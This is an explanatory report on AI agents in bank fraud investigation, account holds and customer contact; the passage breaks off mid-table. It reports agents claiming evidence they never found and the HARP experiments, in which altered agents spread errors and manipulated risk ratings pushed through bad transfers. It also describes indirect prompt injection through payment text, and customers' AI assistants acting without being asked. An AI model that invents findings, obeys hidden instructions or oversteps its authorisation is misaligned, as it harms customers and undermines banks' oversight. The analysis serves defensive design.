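The language model has a smaller role in OCBC's system. A conventional model picks out likely mule accounts, the language model explains the ten factors that contributed most to each score, and analysts make the decision. In live use, analysts confirmed 89 per cent of the cases the new system selected, compared with 61 per cent under the bank's old rules. This improvement is mostly due to the conventional model, which chose the cases. The analysts also saw the explanations before they decided, and a persuasive explanation may have made them more likely to agree.

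### Invented evidence

An agent can report something it never found. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of models and software on 230 financial tasks and checked for claims that were missing from the agent's record of its work and contradicted by outside evidence. Accounting for these claims lowered the leading system's score by 7.58 points and moved it to fourth place. A bank that chose an agent by how good its answers looked could therefore choose the wrong one.

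Small distortions are harder to notice than invented transactions. Zhang and colleagues compared three language models on 20 confirmed mule cases. The most common faults included exaggerating how much a factor had contributed to the score, occasionally tenfold, and misinterpreting the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. The model the bank chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Its instructions allow it to mention only the ten factors it is given, but Zhang and colleagues warn that some misleading statements will still get through.

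A bank can catch some of these errors by requiring the agent to link each claim to a database record and having ordinary software compare the two. This works well for amounts and dates but is less useful for a claim such as "this spending is out of character", which can be wrong even when every number behind it is correct.

### How one error spreads

Suppose an agent misreads a time zone and concludes that a customer logged in from two countries within an hour. The next agent searches for other signs that someone has taken over the account and finds a new phone. The report now contains two pieces of evidence, although the phone seemed suspicious only because of the first agent's mistake.

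Such a mistake is hard to catch at the end of an FAA investigation because the detective agent bases its verdict on the report and can't tell whether an earlier agent misread a chart or left out something in the customer's favour. Errors are also more likely in longer investigations. If each of seven steps had a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious mistake, about 13 per cent of investigations would contain at least one.

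*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a change to one agent spreads to others. It simulates a finance company with seven specialist agents, including ones for risk, fraud and compliance. Several of these agents must check a transfer before the company approves it, and a fixed rule rejects it if a required agent objects.

The researchers ran each request twice from the same starting data, once normally and once with a deliberate change to an agent or to the information it used. They then scored how much the output of every agent differed between the two runs, taking account of numbers, wording and decisions. Their measure of spread is:

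amplification = total change across all agents / change in the altered agents

The researchers ran 12 scenarios with 100 requests each, and half the requests triggered the deliberate change. When they altered one agent, the amplification averaged 3.9. That agent's own output changed by 0.22 on their scale and the total change was 0.87, so the unaltered agents together changed about three times as much as the altered one.

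Attacks succeeded most often when the altered agent understated the risk: 88 per cent got through, compared with 44 per cent when it changed a share price and 42 per cent when it redirected a transfer. Later agents treat a risk rating as evidence, so changing it affects how they interpret everything else.

An amplification of 3.9 doesn't mean that customers lose 3.9 times as much money. Some of the measured change may be ordinary variation, because language models often word the same answer differently from one run to the next. The ratio also falls automatically when more agents are altered, because their changes count in the denominator. Attacks that altered several agents at once had a ratio of about 1.5, but they scored higher on a separate scale of severity. The most severe attacks lay dormant for a time before taking effect.

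The experiment is mainly about attackers who want a bad transfer approved or wrong advice given. The same mechanism could presumably harm innocent customers if an early agent overstated the risk and the others followed, but Rahman and colleagues didn't test this. Their rejection rule also creates a problem for innocent customers. If four agents each wrongly objected to 1 per cent of legitimate transfers, and their errors were unrelated, the company would reject almost 4 per cent of them.

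As a defence, adding safety instructions to the prompts reduced the success rate of attacks on a single agent only from 58 to 57 per cent. A guard that compared each agent's answer with the records of its work reduced the rate to 25 per cent, but it also blocked about a third of harmless requests. At a bank, those blocked requests would be false positives caused by the protection against manipulated agents.

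### When the agents share a model

A second agent that checks the first one's work is most useful if it makes different mistakes. In many systems it probably won't, because all the agents run on the same language model. Shuster and colleagues built both the orchestrator and the vision agent on GPT-4o, and CASE uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the interview, the safety filter and the analysis of the transcript.

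Suppose a bank freezes an account only if two agents agree that it is fraudulent, and each agent is wrong about a proportion p of innocent customers. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the proportion of innocent customers whose accounts the bank freezes is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 5 per cent and the agents' errors are unrelated, the bank freezes 0.25 per cent of innocent customers' accounts. If the correlation is 0.5, the figure is 2.6 per cent, about ten times higher. If the agents always make the same mistakes, it is 5 per cent, the same as with one agent.

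Using a different model for the second agent should lower the correlation. Naik and colleagues used a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to evaluate drafts during development. But agents with different models can still make the same mistakes if they read the same faulty records. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, attacks that corrupted shared information succeeded most often, about 71 per cent of the time, even though the agents themselves were working normally.

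The guard reduced the figure for these attacks to 5 per cent, but it again blocked about a third of harmless requests. A more modest precaution is to have the second agent start from the original records without seeing the first agent's conclusion. This would prevent it from copying the first agent's reasoning errors, but it could still be misled by errors in the records.

### Hostile text in the case file

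An investigating agent reads text written by outsiders, such as payment references, merchant names and documents that customers upload. The agent's language model receives this text in much the same form as the bank's instructions, so it may follow an instruction hidden in the text. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A criminal could use it to make a fraud look harmless or to cast suspicion on someone else.

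Text can accidentally distort a verdict. Most merchant names in one of the FAA's datasets contained the word "fraud", and the model judged every payment fraudulent until the researchers removed the word. A human analyst would surely have noticed how common it was.

Gabani cites a public competition in which people tried to manipulate 13 leading models through the material the models read. All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Even at the lowest rate, a criminal who made 100 independent attempts would have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A bank could reduce the danger by limiting repeated attempts and checking an agent's findings against records that outsiders can't edit.

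Agents may also reveal customers' information to one another without any attack. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,488 exchanges in which one agent asked for help from another that held sensitive data. When the researchers raised the level of trust between the agents, the agents completed more tasks but also disclosed more than the task required. For example, an agent that needed only a team's total pay might receive each person's name and salary.

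CASE avoids much of this risk by keeping users' account and transaction data out of the interviewing agent's prompts, so a manipulated agent has little to reveal. An agent that investigates payments needs such data, but the bank can give it only the records relevant to one alert and separate the agent that reads outside text from any software that can act on the account.

### Time, cost and other missing measurements

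Gabani's review proposes the minimum a bank should know before it relies on a language model: the time and cost of each decision, the point at which the model's output triggers an action, whether its explanations match the evidence, and how it behaves under attack. Most published work on fraud provides far less information than this.

None of the 18 fraud studies in the review reported how long each decision took or what it cost in dollars. One reported the time to process cases in bulk, and the FAA study reported token use. Gabani credits three studies with evidence from people, but one is the FAA study, whose ratings came from a language model. The review also found no test of a complete fraud-review system against several kinds of attack. The review covers studies up to May 2026, and some later studies have begun to address these gaps.

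The table shows what the main studies in this area measured.

| Study | Time per case | Cost per case | Calibration | Resistance to manipulation | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuster and colleagues | No | Tokens only | No | No | No |
| Naik and colleagues | Investigators' ratings only | No | No | No | Six investigators rated drafts |
| Jaipuria and colleagues | No | No | No | Tests for unsafe replies | 83.8% on whether there was a scam |
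| Sharma | No | No | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5.7 seconds to write an explanation | No | Conventional model only | No | Analysts confirmed 89% of cases |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes, in a simulation | Tokens only | No | 12 attack scenarios | No |

The calibration result at OCBC is encouraging. Among cases that scored 0.8 or more, the predicted and actual rates of mule accounts differed by about two percentage points on average. The bank can use this result to judge how far to trust the conventional model's score, but it doesn't apply to an agent's verdict, which may come without a probability.

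Research on IT security gives a rough idea of time and cost. A system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) took an average of 12.7 seconds and about 11 cents to investigate an alert. A payment investigation that took as long would miss the 10-second limit for instant payments in euro, so the bank would have to accept or refuse the payment before the agent had finished. The findings could still help the bank decide what to do about the account.

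Cost is less of an obstacle. The security system used about 34,000 tokens per alert. At the same price per token, an FAA investigation would cost roughly 70 to 80 cents, much less than the £20 cost of a mistaken hold in the earlier example. Difficult cases can cost much more. In *AMLBench* (2026), a test of agents that trace stolen cryptocurrency, GPT-6 Astra used about 90,000 tokens on one case and more than 7 million on the theft from the exchange Bybit.

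### Should an agent's finding trigger a restriction?

Taken at face value, the FAA's results would justify automatic freezes. Suppose the imaginary bank sent the FAA all 10,799 alerts from one day, including 800 frauds. At the error rates in the weaker of its two tests, the FAA would identify 787 of the frauds and wrongly label about 240 legitimate payments as fraud. Around 77 per cent of its fraud findings would be correct, well above the 37.5 per cent threshold for a freeze. Its findings would still meet that threshold if it mislabelled about 13 per cent of the legitimate payments.

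There is little reason to rely on that generous margin. The tests used synthetic payments, and a legitimate payment that triggers an alert at a real bank is likely to look more like fraud than an ordinary one does. Sharma's agent did worse than the score alone on a small set of difficult cases. Neither study tested what happens when a criminal writes some of the evidence.

A verdict of "fraud" without a probability is also a poor basis for choosing between a hold and a freeze, because the cost rule requires one. Even if 77 per cent of an agent's findings were correct, some would be nearly certain and others little better than guesses. The bank would have to test whether the agent can distinguish its stronger findings from its weaker ones.

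No published result yet justifies freezing an account based on an agent's finding without prior review. OCBC's results are the strongest evidence here because they come from real customers, but they support a system in which analysts decide. Zhang and colleagues state that the bank doesn't act against a customer based on the language model's text alone.

The argument is weaker against a short hold, because the imaginary bank can already justify holding every payment that raises an alert without waiting for an agent to investigate. The agent's finding would matter more for deciding whether to release the payment, but the evidence conflicts here too. At the FAA's error rates, only about one in 750 of the payments it cleared would be fraudulent, whereas Sharma's agent was wrong in six of the eight cases where it cleared a payment against the score.

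Most of these systems ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may well do better. A bank could test this by running an agent on live alerts for several months without letting it affect any account. The bank would then compare the agent's verdicts with decisions based on the score alone and with confirmed outcomes, including those of a random sample of released payments.

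## How software restricts an account and lifts the restriction

A language model produces only text, so its findings can affect an account only if the bank has connected it to a tool that holds payments or freezes accounts. The design of that connection limits the harm a wrong finding can do.

### From a finding to a command

Suppose that at 11.40 on a Friday night someone logs in to a customer's account from an unfamiliar phone, changes the password and orders a £500 payment to a new payee. Another £4,500 remains in the account. An agent investigates and suspects an account takeover.

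In a cautious design, the agent can act on the bank's systems only by submitting a request, which a separate program checks against a fixed policy. The request names the account, the restriction, how long it should last and the records that support it. The policy might let the agent hold payments for up to four hours but require an employee's approval for a freeze. It might also limit the agent to 200 holds an hour and forbid it to renew a hold.

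Because this program contains no language model, hidden text that deceives the agent can't widen the agent's permissions. The text could still lead the agent to request a permitted hold on the wrong account, which is one reason for the hourly limit. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a Bank of England discussion group, mention predefined "circuit breakers" as a possible control on some high-risk uses of AI. Fixed limits may also be easier to maintain than constant supervision. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from regulated firms wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes.

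If the request passes, the program sends a command to the core banking system, which keeps the balances and processes payments. Each request needs its own reference number. Otherwise, if the connection fails and the program sends the command twice, the system may record two holds, and lifting one would leave the customer's money blocked.

The program also writes a log of the request, the evidence at the time, the policy check and the command. The agent shouldn't write this log, because agents sometimes report things they never found.

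The core system should store the expiry time alongside the restriction, so that the hold still ends on time if the agent crashes. Lifting a hold also needs its own permissions, since a criminal who tricks the agent into lifting one could take the money. A bank might therefore let software lift a hold only when it expires or when the customer has proved their identity, and leave all other releases to staff.

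Deloitte, a consultancy, warns that wrongly configured permissions could cause unauthorised access to data or endless loops of tasks that are hard to detect and harder to undo. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* describes two types of agent at the American bank BNY, neither of which has broad access to company information. One writes fixes for weaknesses in the bank's software and asks a manager to approve them, while the other validates payment instructions.

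### An immediate freeze or a hold that lapses

After the Friday night login, the bank could immediately freeze the whole account until an employee lifts the freeze. Or it could hold the £500 payment, and any later payment ordered from the new phone, for four hours, while the customer's card and standing orders keep working. If an analyst confirmed the suspicion in that time, the bank would freeze the account. Otherwise, the holds would lapse.

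| What happened | Immediate freeze | Hold that lapses |
|---|---|---|
| The owner bought a phone; an analyst checks in time | The account is unusable until the check | The payment is late |
| The owner bought a phone; nobody checks | The account is unusable all weekend | The payment is four hours late |
| A criminal took over; an analyst checks in time | The £5,000 is safe | The £5,000 is safe |
| A criminal took over; nobody checks | The £5,000 is safe | The criminal can take the £5,000 |

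The designs differ most when nobody checks. The bank's delay then harms innocent customers under the immediate freeze, but under the lapsing hold it harms fraud victims, or the bank if it has to refund them.

Suppose that analysts reach nine in ten cases within four hours and always judge them correctly. As in the earlier examples, a hold costs an innocent customer £20 and a long freeze costs £300. A freeze that an analyst lifts within four hours costs £40. If the probability of takeover is 5 per cent, the expected cost is £63 for the immediate freeze and £44 for the lapsing hold. If the probability is 20 per cent, the expected cost is £53 for the freeze and £116 for the hold.

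The break-even point is about 8 per cent. If analysts reached 99 in 100 cases in time, it would rise to 31 per cent. A bank with good night staffing can therefore let unchecked holds lapse in far more cases. If a bank has no fraud analysts working at weekends, it will lose a lot of money when its holds lapse on Saturday morning. A bank can also choose the default case by case, so that an unchecked hold lapses when suspicion is weak and becomes a freeze when suspicion is strong.

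When a hold on a payment lapses, the bank can either send the payment or cancel it and leave the money in the account. Cancelling makes an innocent customer order the payment again, but a criminal would have to do the same, which gives the bank another chance to notice the fraud.

South Korea's *Special Act on the Prevention of Telecommunications-based Financial Fraud* (the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation of the version in force from November 2023) sets out a similar escalation. A bank with sufficient grounds for suspicion must delay or suspend transfers and withdrawals from all or part of an account. It must also promptly notify the customer and verify their identity. If the account turns out not to be used for fraud, the bank must cancel the delay or suspension, but if the account still appears to be used for fraud, the bank must suspend all payments from it.

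### Temporary restrictions and lasting harm

An agent needs less certainty to impose a narrow, short and reversible restriction because it costs an innocent customer less. The same reasoning applies to extending a restriction. If the first four hours of a hold on £500 cost an innocent customer £20 and the next three days cost another £200, a 3.8 per cent probability of fraud justifies the first period, but the extension requires a probability above 28.6 per cent. An agent that could keep renewing its own four-hour hold on the same evidence could in effect restrict the money indefinitely.

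Restricting an account can cause harm that lasts after software restores access to the money, and banks can easily underestimate it. A customer may have missed a rent payment, for example, or a shopkeeper may no longer trust bank transfers.

In September 2025, Thai banks suspended about 10,000 accounts in a week while tracing stolen money from account to account, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). A senior official said these weren't account freezes, because each suspension covered only the suspicious sum and lasted at most seven days. By that description, the restrictions were narrow and temporary enough to require little certainty of fraud.

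People reacted as though any account might be frozen next. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reports long queues at cash machines and food sellers who put up signs refusing transfers. One vendor, who took 70 to 80 per cent of sales by transfer, told The Phuket News that a freeze would make it impossible to buy stock. MLex's *Thailand's central bank freezes accounts in fraud crackdown* (2025) reports that the suspensions left some customers with negative balances, which could happen if a bank held a sum that the customer had already spent. Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank later attributed the withdrawals to fear of the measures. Adding up the harm to restricted customers would leave out the harm to people who changed their behaviour without being restricted.

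Officials targeted a wide range of accounts because victims took about 20 hours on average to realise they had been scammed and report it, by which time criminals had moved the money through other accounts and spent some of it. After the outcry, banks promised to release innocent customers' accounts within four hours, or one working day at most, instead of three to seven days. The central bank also planned software that would lift suspensions on innocent accounts without waiting for the customer to complain. Automatic release has received much less attention than automatic restriction, although it would help customers who don't know how to appeal.

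It is unclear how many of the suspensions were mistakes. Banks released only 11 of more than 100 accounts they reviewed on 14 September, but that figure can't be used to estimate the false-positive rate. The Nation reports that most of the others had a direct link to the trail of stolen money, but an honest shopkeeper paid with stolen money would have such a link too. In Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025), a central bank official blames the low number of releases on "verification limitations".

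Thai policy has since moved towards broader restrictions in at least one respect. Draft criteria reported by Thairath would suspend all of an identified money mule's accounts at every bank, and would let banks freeze high-risk accounts before any victim came forward.

### What banks have automated

Commonwealth Bank of Australia has one of the best-documented fraud agents, which it announced on 24 April 2026. According to CommBank (2026), the agent continuously monitors transactions and payments for new fraud patterns, assesses the severity and context of each pattern it identifies, and drafts a detection rule to intercept similar payments. The bank's fraud analytics team reviews and approves each rule before it takes effect. MPA's *CommBank rolls out AI agent as it probes $1bn mortgage fraud* also reports that the bank doesn't apply proposed rules automatically.

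The bank's own data scientists and engineers built the system in three months. It has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, so it has considerable influence even though it can't activate anything itself.

Approving a rule is very different from approving a restriction, because nobody has to look at the individual payments the rule stops. Commonwealth Bank processes more than 20 million payments a day, so a rule that wrongly stopped 0.01 per cent of them would affect more than 2,000 legitimate payments daily. Staff can read a rule and test it on past payments before it affects anyone, but they can't do the same with an agent's judgement about a case that hasn't happened yet.

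The bank says its fraud detection technology helped reduce fraud losses by more than 20 per cent in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. This is the bank's own figure and has no control group, so changes in criminals' behaviour or in the bank's other defences could explain some or all of the fall. It is also weak evidence about the agent, because the half-year ended in December 2025, almost four months before the announcement, and the bank credits its detection technology as a whole.

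AI agents with broad autonomy appear to be rare, at least in Britain. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their latest survey of AI use on 26 October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent (about two firms) had agents with broad autonomy, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

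Most of the agents recommend actions that people then decide on and carry out. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that, even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 per cent of firms expected agents to perform high-impact activities such as approving customer outcomes, executing trades and initiating payments. Freezing an account isn't among the examples, though it seems to belong in the same group.

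Software may also restrict accounts without human approval at the other 98 per cent of firms, because fixed rules and conventional models can stop payments automatically without an agent. The previous survey, in 2024, asked about AI more generally. It found that 55 per cent of uses involved some automated decision-making and 2 per cent were fully autonomous, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. That 2 per cent isn't comparable with the 2026 figure, because the 2024 survey counted uses of AI and the 2026 survey counted firms.

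Figures from other surveys are much higher. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and 93 per cent of those gave them autonomy. That is 58 per cent of all firms, compared with 2 per cent in the British survey. The most likely explanation is that the Alliance's survey counted any autonomy, while the British survey counted only broad autonomy. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in which more than half of firms were experimenting with agents and about 21 per cent had moved beyond pilots.

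*Agents of Change* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, describes agents that detect fraud in real time in live contact centres, and stresses that these are working systems rather than pilots. This is compatible with the British survey, because an agent can detect fraud during a call and leave an employee to restrict the account. Neither the survey summaries nor techUK's description identifies a bank whose agent freezes accounts on its own. However, the firms with broadly autonomous agents are anonymous, and a bank might not want to tell criminals or customers about such a system.

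There is clearer evidence of governments encouraging automatic restrictions that do not use AI agents. Under a South Korean plan from February 2023, described in Asia Business Daily's *Relief for Victims of New 'Account Threat' Scam... Allowing 'Partial Payment Suspension'*, staff would monitor suspicious transactions from 9 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays, when 90 per cent of phone scams took place. At night, at weekends and on holidays, software would suspend payments automatically, without prior review by staff.

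South Korean banks also share their suspicions through an AI-based platform that began operating in October 2025. Over nine months they shared 463,000 pieces of information about suspected phone scams, and payments were then suspended on 7,009 accounts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Information Sharing Blocks 66.3 Billion Won in Damages*. That is about 1.5 suspensions per 100 pieces of information, so most evidently didn't lead to one. Since 4 August 2026, telecom companies and investigators have also been able to share information more easily, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Anti-Vishing Information Sharing via ASAP Available for Financial, Telecom and Investigation Data* (2026). Wider sharing should help banks find mule accounts sooner, but it also allows one institution's mistake to affect a customer's accounts at other institutions.

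### Freezes that criminals provoke

Criminals can exploit a system that restricts accounts quickly and predictably. In South Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *Unknown Money in Your Account?*, criminals transfer money to a stranger's account and then tell the bank that it was sent by mistake to a phone scammer. The bank must suspend the account immediately, and all remote transactions in the account holder's name stop as well. The criminals then demand payment from the account holder for lifting the freeze.

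One man received 1 million won from a stranger on a Friday night. Over the next three days, the sender made a series of 1-won transfers, each with a message threatening a police report unless the man got in touch. Some attackers never ask for money and get the account frozen out of revenge. Small businesses and self-employed people are common targets, according to Asia Business Daily, perhaps because many display their account numbers so customers can pay.

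Lying to the bank in this way is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. But some attackers don't need to lie, because they send the target money stolen in a real phone scam, and the scam victim's honest report triggers the freeze. Checking whether that report is true would not protect the account holder.

The law also gives banks a reason to suspend first. Under the November 2023 version of the Act, a bank that fails to act on a report must compensate a customer who loses money as a result. The Act allows fines for failing to lift a suspension when required, but it does not require banks to compensate the holder of a wrongly suspended account.

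An AI agent could look for signs of blackmail, such as threatening messages in the payment records or a stranger's deposit that the account holder never touched. But a mule account can look much the same if the bank suspends it before the mule moves the money. The agent would therefore be more useful for speeding up the release of a suspended account than for deciding whether to suspend it.

A better defence is for the bank to hold only the disputed deposit. The account holder can then still use all their own money, so the blackmailer has little to offer in exchange for payment. The South Korean government proposed this in its 2023 plan, for cases where the bank finds that the account wasn't used to obtain the proceeds of fraud.

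Yet account holders still faced months-long restrictions. In May 2026 the country's financial supervisor announced that banks would normally decide objections within five business days, according to Asia Business Daily's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?*. Requests for more documents can extend this to 13 business days. If the deposit is small, the account has never been suspended before and its other transactions are clearly living expenses, the bank must promptly release everything except the disputed sum. The blackmailer then has leverage for days rather than months, although a shop that can't pay suppliers for a week may still give in.

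Nobody has published a count of provoked freezes. South Korean institutions suspended 27,652 accounts in 2023 and 32,409 in 2024, for all reasons. Lee (2026) reports in *KB Kookmin Bank, Shinhan Bank and Peers See Fraud-Linked Account Freezes* that five large banks froze 72,128 accounts between January and May 2026, up from 32,683 in the same months of 2025. The two sets of figures probably use different definitions. Unless freezes surged in 2025, five banks are unlikely to have frozen more accounts in five months than the whole country did in 2024. Industry officials attribute the 2026 increase mainly to newer frauds such as investment scams.

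### Customers' own AI assistants

Software that logs in to a customer's account with the right password may now be an AI assistant that the customer has asked to review their spending or pay a bill. Until recently, such a login was a fairly good sign of fraud. On 22 October 2026 the news site Axios reported that large American banks had found these assistants operating in customers' accounts. Reuters confirmed the same day that major banks were blocking them, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

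Most of these customers had shared their passwords willingly, which usually breaks the bank's terms. Axios also found some evidence of assistants doing things nobody had asked for. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes one that called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

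The problem may still be small. The brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking attempts by major AI assistants in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents* reports that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, thought the number was low because few people yet used assistants for their finances. If he is right, the number will probably grow as more people do.

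An assistant can produce almost the same evidence as the Friday night login. It has the correct password, may connect from a device the bank has never seen, and may pay someone new. A senior bank official quoted in Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) said banks had difficulty telling agents apart, and telling an authorised agent from one that had gone rogue. Even the customer may not be able to settle the matter, because they may have authorised the assistant but not the particular payment it made.

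Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, combines information about the device, the network and the user's behaviour to judge whether a person, an authorised agent or a fraudster controls a session. Biometric Update's *Feedzai adds AI agent detection to digital banking fraud prevention* reports that, by the company's figures, banks detected 44 per cent more fraud in their riskiest sessions with no increase in false positives, and made 6,000 fewer unnecessary identity checks per million logins. These figures cover fraud detection in general and don't show how often the product mistakes a customer's authorised agent for a fraudster. Feedzai's product chief says the two "can look very similar".

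Banks can tolerate some mistakes in identifying the assistant if they choose a narrow restriction. They can end the assistant's session and leave the owner's access alone, which disrupts an innocent customer far less than a freeze. They can also separate permission to view an account from permission to move money. Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, but it allows limited, read-only access through approved data-sharing services. Schwab is building connections that would let assistants check balances without moving money.

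Banks sometimes block AI assistants for reasons other than fraud. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* points out that an assistant could automatically move idle savings to whichever bank pays the most interest, which would threaten a cheap source of funding. A bank's decision to block assistants is therefore weak evidence that they are dangerous.

A more lasting solution would be for assistants to identify themselves and prove what the customer has allowed them to do. The FCA plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Until such a framework exists, a bank will usually have to check with the customer when an unfamiliar assistant orders a payment. An assistant that can also read the customer's texts and emails might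 reply in the customer's place.

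## How AI systems contact customers about suspected fraud

A bank that suspects fraud may contact the customer to warn them, ask whether a payment is genuine, discuss the payment in more depth, or tell them about a restriction. An ordinary program can send warnings and restriction notices from a template. An AI agent is useful when the customer's reply affects what the bank does next.

### Warnings, questions and notices

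Some messages are warnings that need no reply. Commonwealth Bank of Australia sends an average of 40,355 of these a day through its app, according to CommBank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025). That is about twice the 20,000 a day that CommBank (2024) reported, and roughly one warning for every 500 payments the bank processes. Some warnings may not be about payments, because the bank's software also screens events such as password resets and changes of address.

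The bank doesn't publish the share of alerts that are correct. At the Irish fraud rate, the bank's 20 million daily payments would include about 2,000 frauds, so no more than 5 per cent of the alerts could be correct. Fraud may be more common in Australia, but most of the alerts probably still concern legitimate payments. The bank says a newer risk score for online and telephone card purchases made alerts over 14 per cent more accurate on average, but doesn't say how accurate they were before.

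Low precision is acceptable here because a false warning delays an innocent customer by only a few seconds. The app has 9.4 million users, so the average user gets about three alerts every two years. Still, someone who has dismissed several false warnings may well dismiss a correct one.

In a confirmation request, the bank asks whether the customer made a payment, and its system can release or stop the money based on the answer without any employee seeing the case. Customers of the British bank NatWest can answer fraud alerts in its app in real time, according to NatWest Group's *Consumer protection*.

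A conversation lets the bank ask follow-up questions. Starling, a British online bank, has an AI agent in its app that asks customers about payments they are planning. If a customer wants to send £3,000 for a new partner's flight, the agent asks how the couple met, how long they have been together and why the partner can't pay. If the answers fit a known type of fraud, it suggests talking to the bank's support team. The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches AI Scam Intelligence agent* reports that an earlier version, which checked online marketplace listings, raised the rate at which customers cancelled suspicious purchases by 300 per cent. This fourfold increase could be from 1 to 4 per cent or from 20 to 80 per cent. Customers also have to opt in and mention the payment, so the agent can't help victims who see no reason to ask about it.

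A notice tells the customer about a restriction already in force. It should say what the bank has stopped, which cards and payments still work, when the restriction ends and how to challenge it. Banks don't always send a notice. Bank of America, for example, failed to notify cardholders.

### Reaching the customer

Suppose the bank has held the £500 payment from the Friday night login and wants to ask the customer about it. Whoever changed the password may also have changed the phone number, so the software should use contact details that the bank held before the login. It also shouldn't send the question to the unfamiliar phone, because a criminal holding that phone would confirm the payment.

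A phone call can reach customers who don't use the app, but many won't pick up. In *The voice fraud threat to banking*, Goldstein and Sattar (2026) cite surveys in which roughly 85 per cent of consumers no longer answered calls from unknown numbers. They work for a company that sells fraud detection and don't identify the surveys, so the figure is only a rough guide. AviaryAI, which sells AI callers to banks, reports a contact rate of 42 per cent over more than two million calls. Those calls include purposes other than fraud, such as debt collection, and the company may not define a contact as an answered call.

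People have good reason to be wary of calls about suspected fraud, because scammers make them too. WCPO's *Is your bank really calling?* describes a call to Teresa Maddox, whose phone displayed the name of her bank, Wells Fargo. The caller listed five charges in New York and asked whether she had been there recently. Maddox denied making them, and the caller then instructed her to transfer her funds for safety. She lost thousands of dollars. Kenny Sumner lost $15,000 after a similar call that appeared to come from his bank's fraud department.

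A scammer can open a call with the same question a bank's fraud department would ask. The American Bankers Association tells customers that a bank won't press them to act immediately, tell them to move money to another account for safety, or ask them to keep a transaction secret. Scammers tend to make these demands later in the call, when the customer may already trust them.

The advice against urgency is hard for banks to follow, because a hold that lapses in four hours creates a real deadline. An agent can reduce the pressure by saying that the payment is on hold and that the customer can hang up and call back. It should never ask the customer to move money or read out a passcode, because customers would find it harder to recognise fake agents if genuine ones did so even occasionally.

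### Proving who is calling and who is answering

Criminals can make a call appear to come from the bank's own number, so the number on the screen is weak evidence of who is calling. Scripps News' *How to spot a banking scam before you lose everything* recommends hanging up and calling the number on the back of the card. Customers shouldn't test a caller by giving their account number, since the caller may be a criminal.

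Several British banks now let customers check in the app whether a call is really from the bank. Nationwide's app shows either the name of the employee on the line or that the customer isn't on a call with the building society. Monzo and Starling have similar displays, Barclays staff can send a secure notification during the call, and Revolut's app automatically detects calls and shows whether they are with Revolut. Customers of many other banks can dial 159 to reach their bank, where staff can confirm whether the call was real. Monzo customers have reported identifying more than 18,000 attempted frauds with the bank's tool since 2023, according to Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool*, but the number of customers who didn't check is unknown.

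A bank that hires an outside company's AI caller must connect it to the check in the bank's app that shows customers whether the bank is calling them. Otherwise the app will show that a genuine call isn't from the bank, and a sensible customer will hang up.

Phone networks can also display a verified company name before the customer answers. Goldstein and Sattar say that identity checks built into the network cover nearly all UK subscribers. But they point out that a displayed name doesn't prevent deception later in the call, and a customer may still trust a criminal whose call shows no verified name.

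The bank also has to verify the customer's identity, and a familiar voice is weak evidence now that software can copy one. The Philadelphia Fed describes a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates who approved a $35 million transfer after a call from a synthetic voice imitating an executive the manager had spoken to before. Tools exist to detect synthetic voices, but Goldstein and Sattar warn that many are less accurate on ordinary phone lines because of noise and compression.

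Asking the question in the bank's app solves much of the problem of how the customer and the bank can verify each other. The message can ask the customer to open the app as usual, so it needs no link or phone number that a criminal could imitate. The customer then knows that the question comes from the bank, and a fingerprint or face check on a phone registered long before the alert gives the bank good evidence of who is answering. The check also makes it harder for a customer's AI assistant to reply on its own. The check can still fail if a criminal controls the phone remotely, so Santander's app blocks banking actions when it detects remote-access software.

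### What "yes, it was me" is worth

The customer's answer mainly shows whether they made the payment. Suppose the bank asks about 1,000 held payments, of which 930 are legitimate, 35 are unauthorised and 35 are scams. The table shows the answers if 98 per cent of legitimate payers and 95 per cent of scam victims say yes, and criminals answer yes to 5 per cent of the questions about unauthorised payments.

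| Payment | Before the question | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 930 | 911 | 19 |
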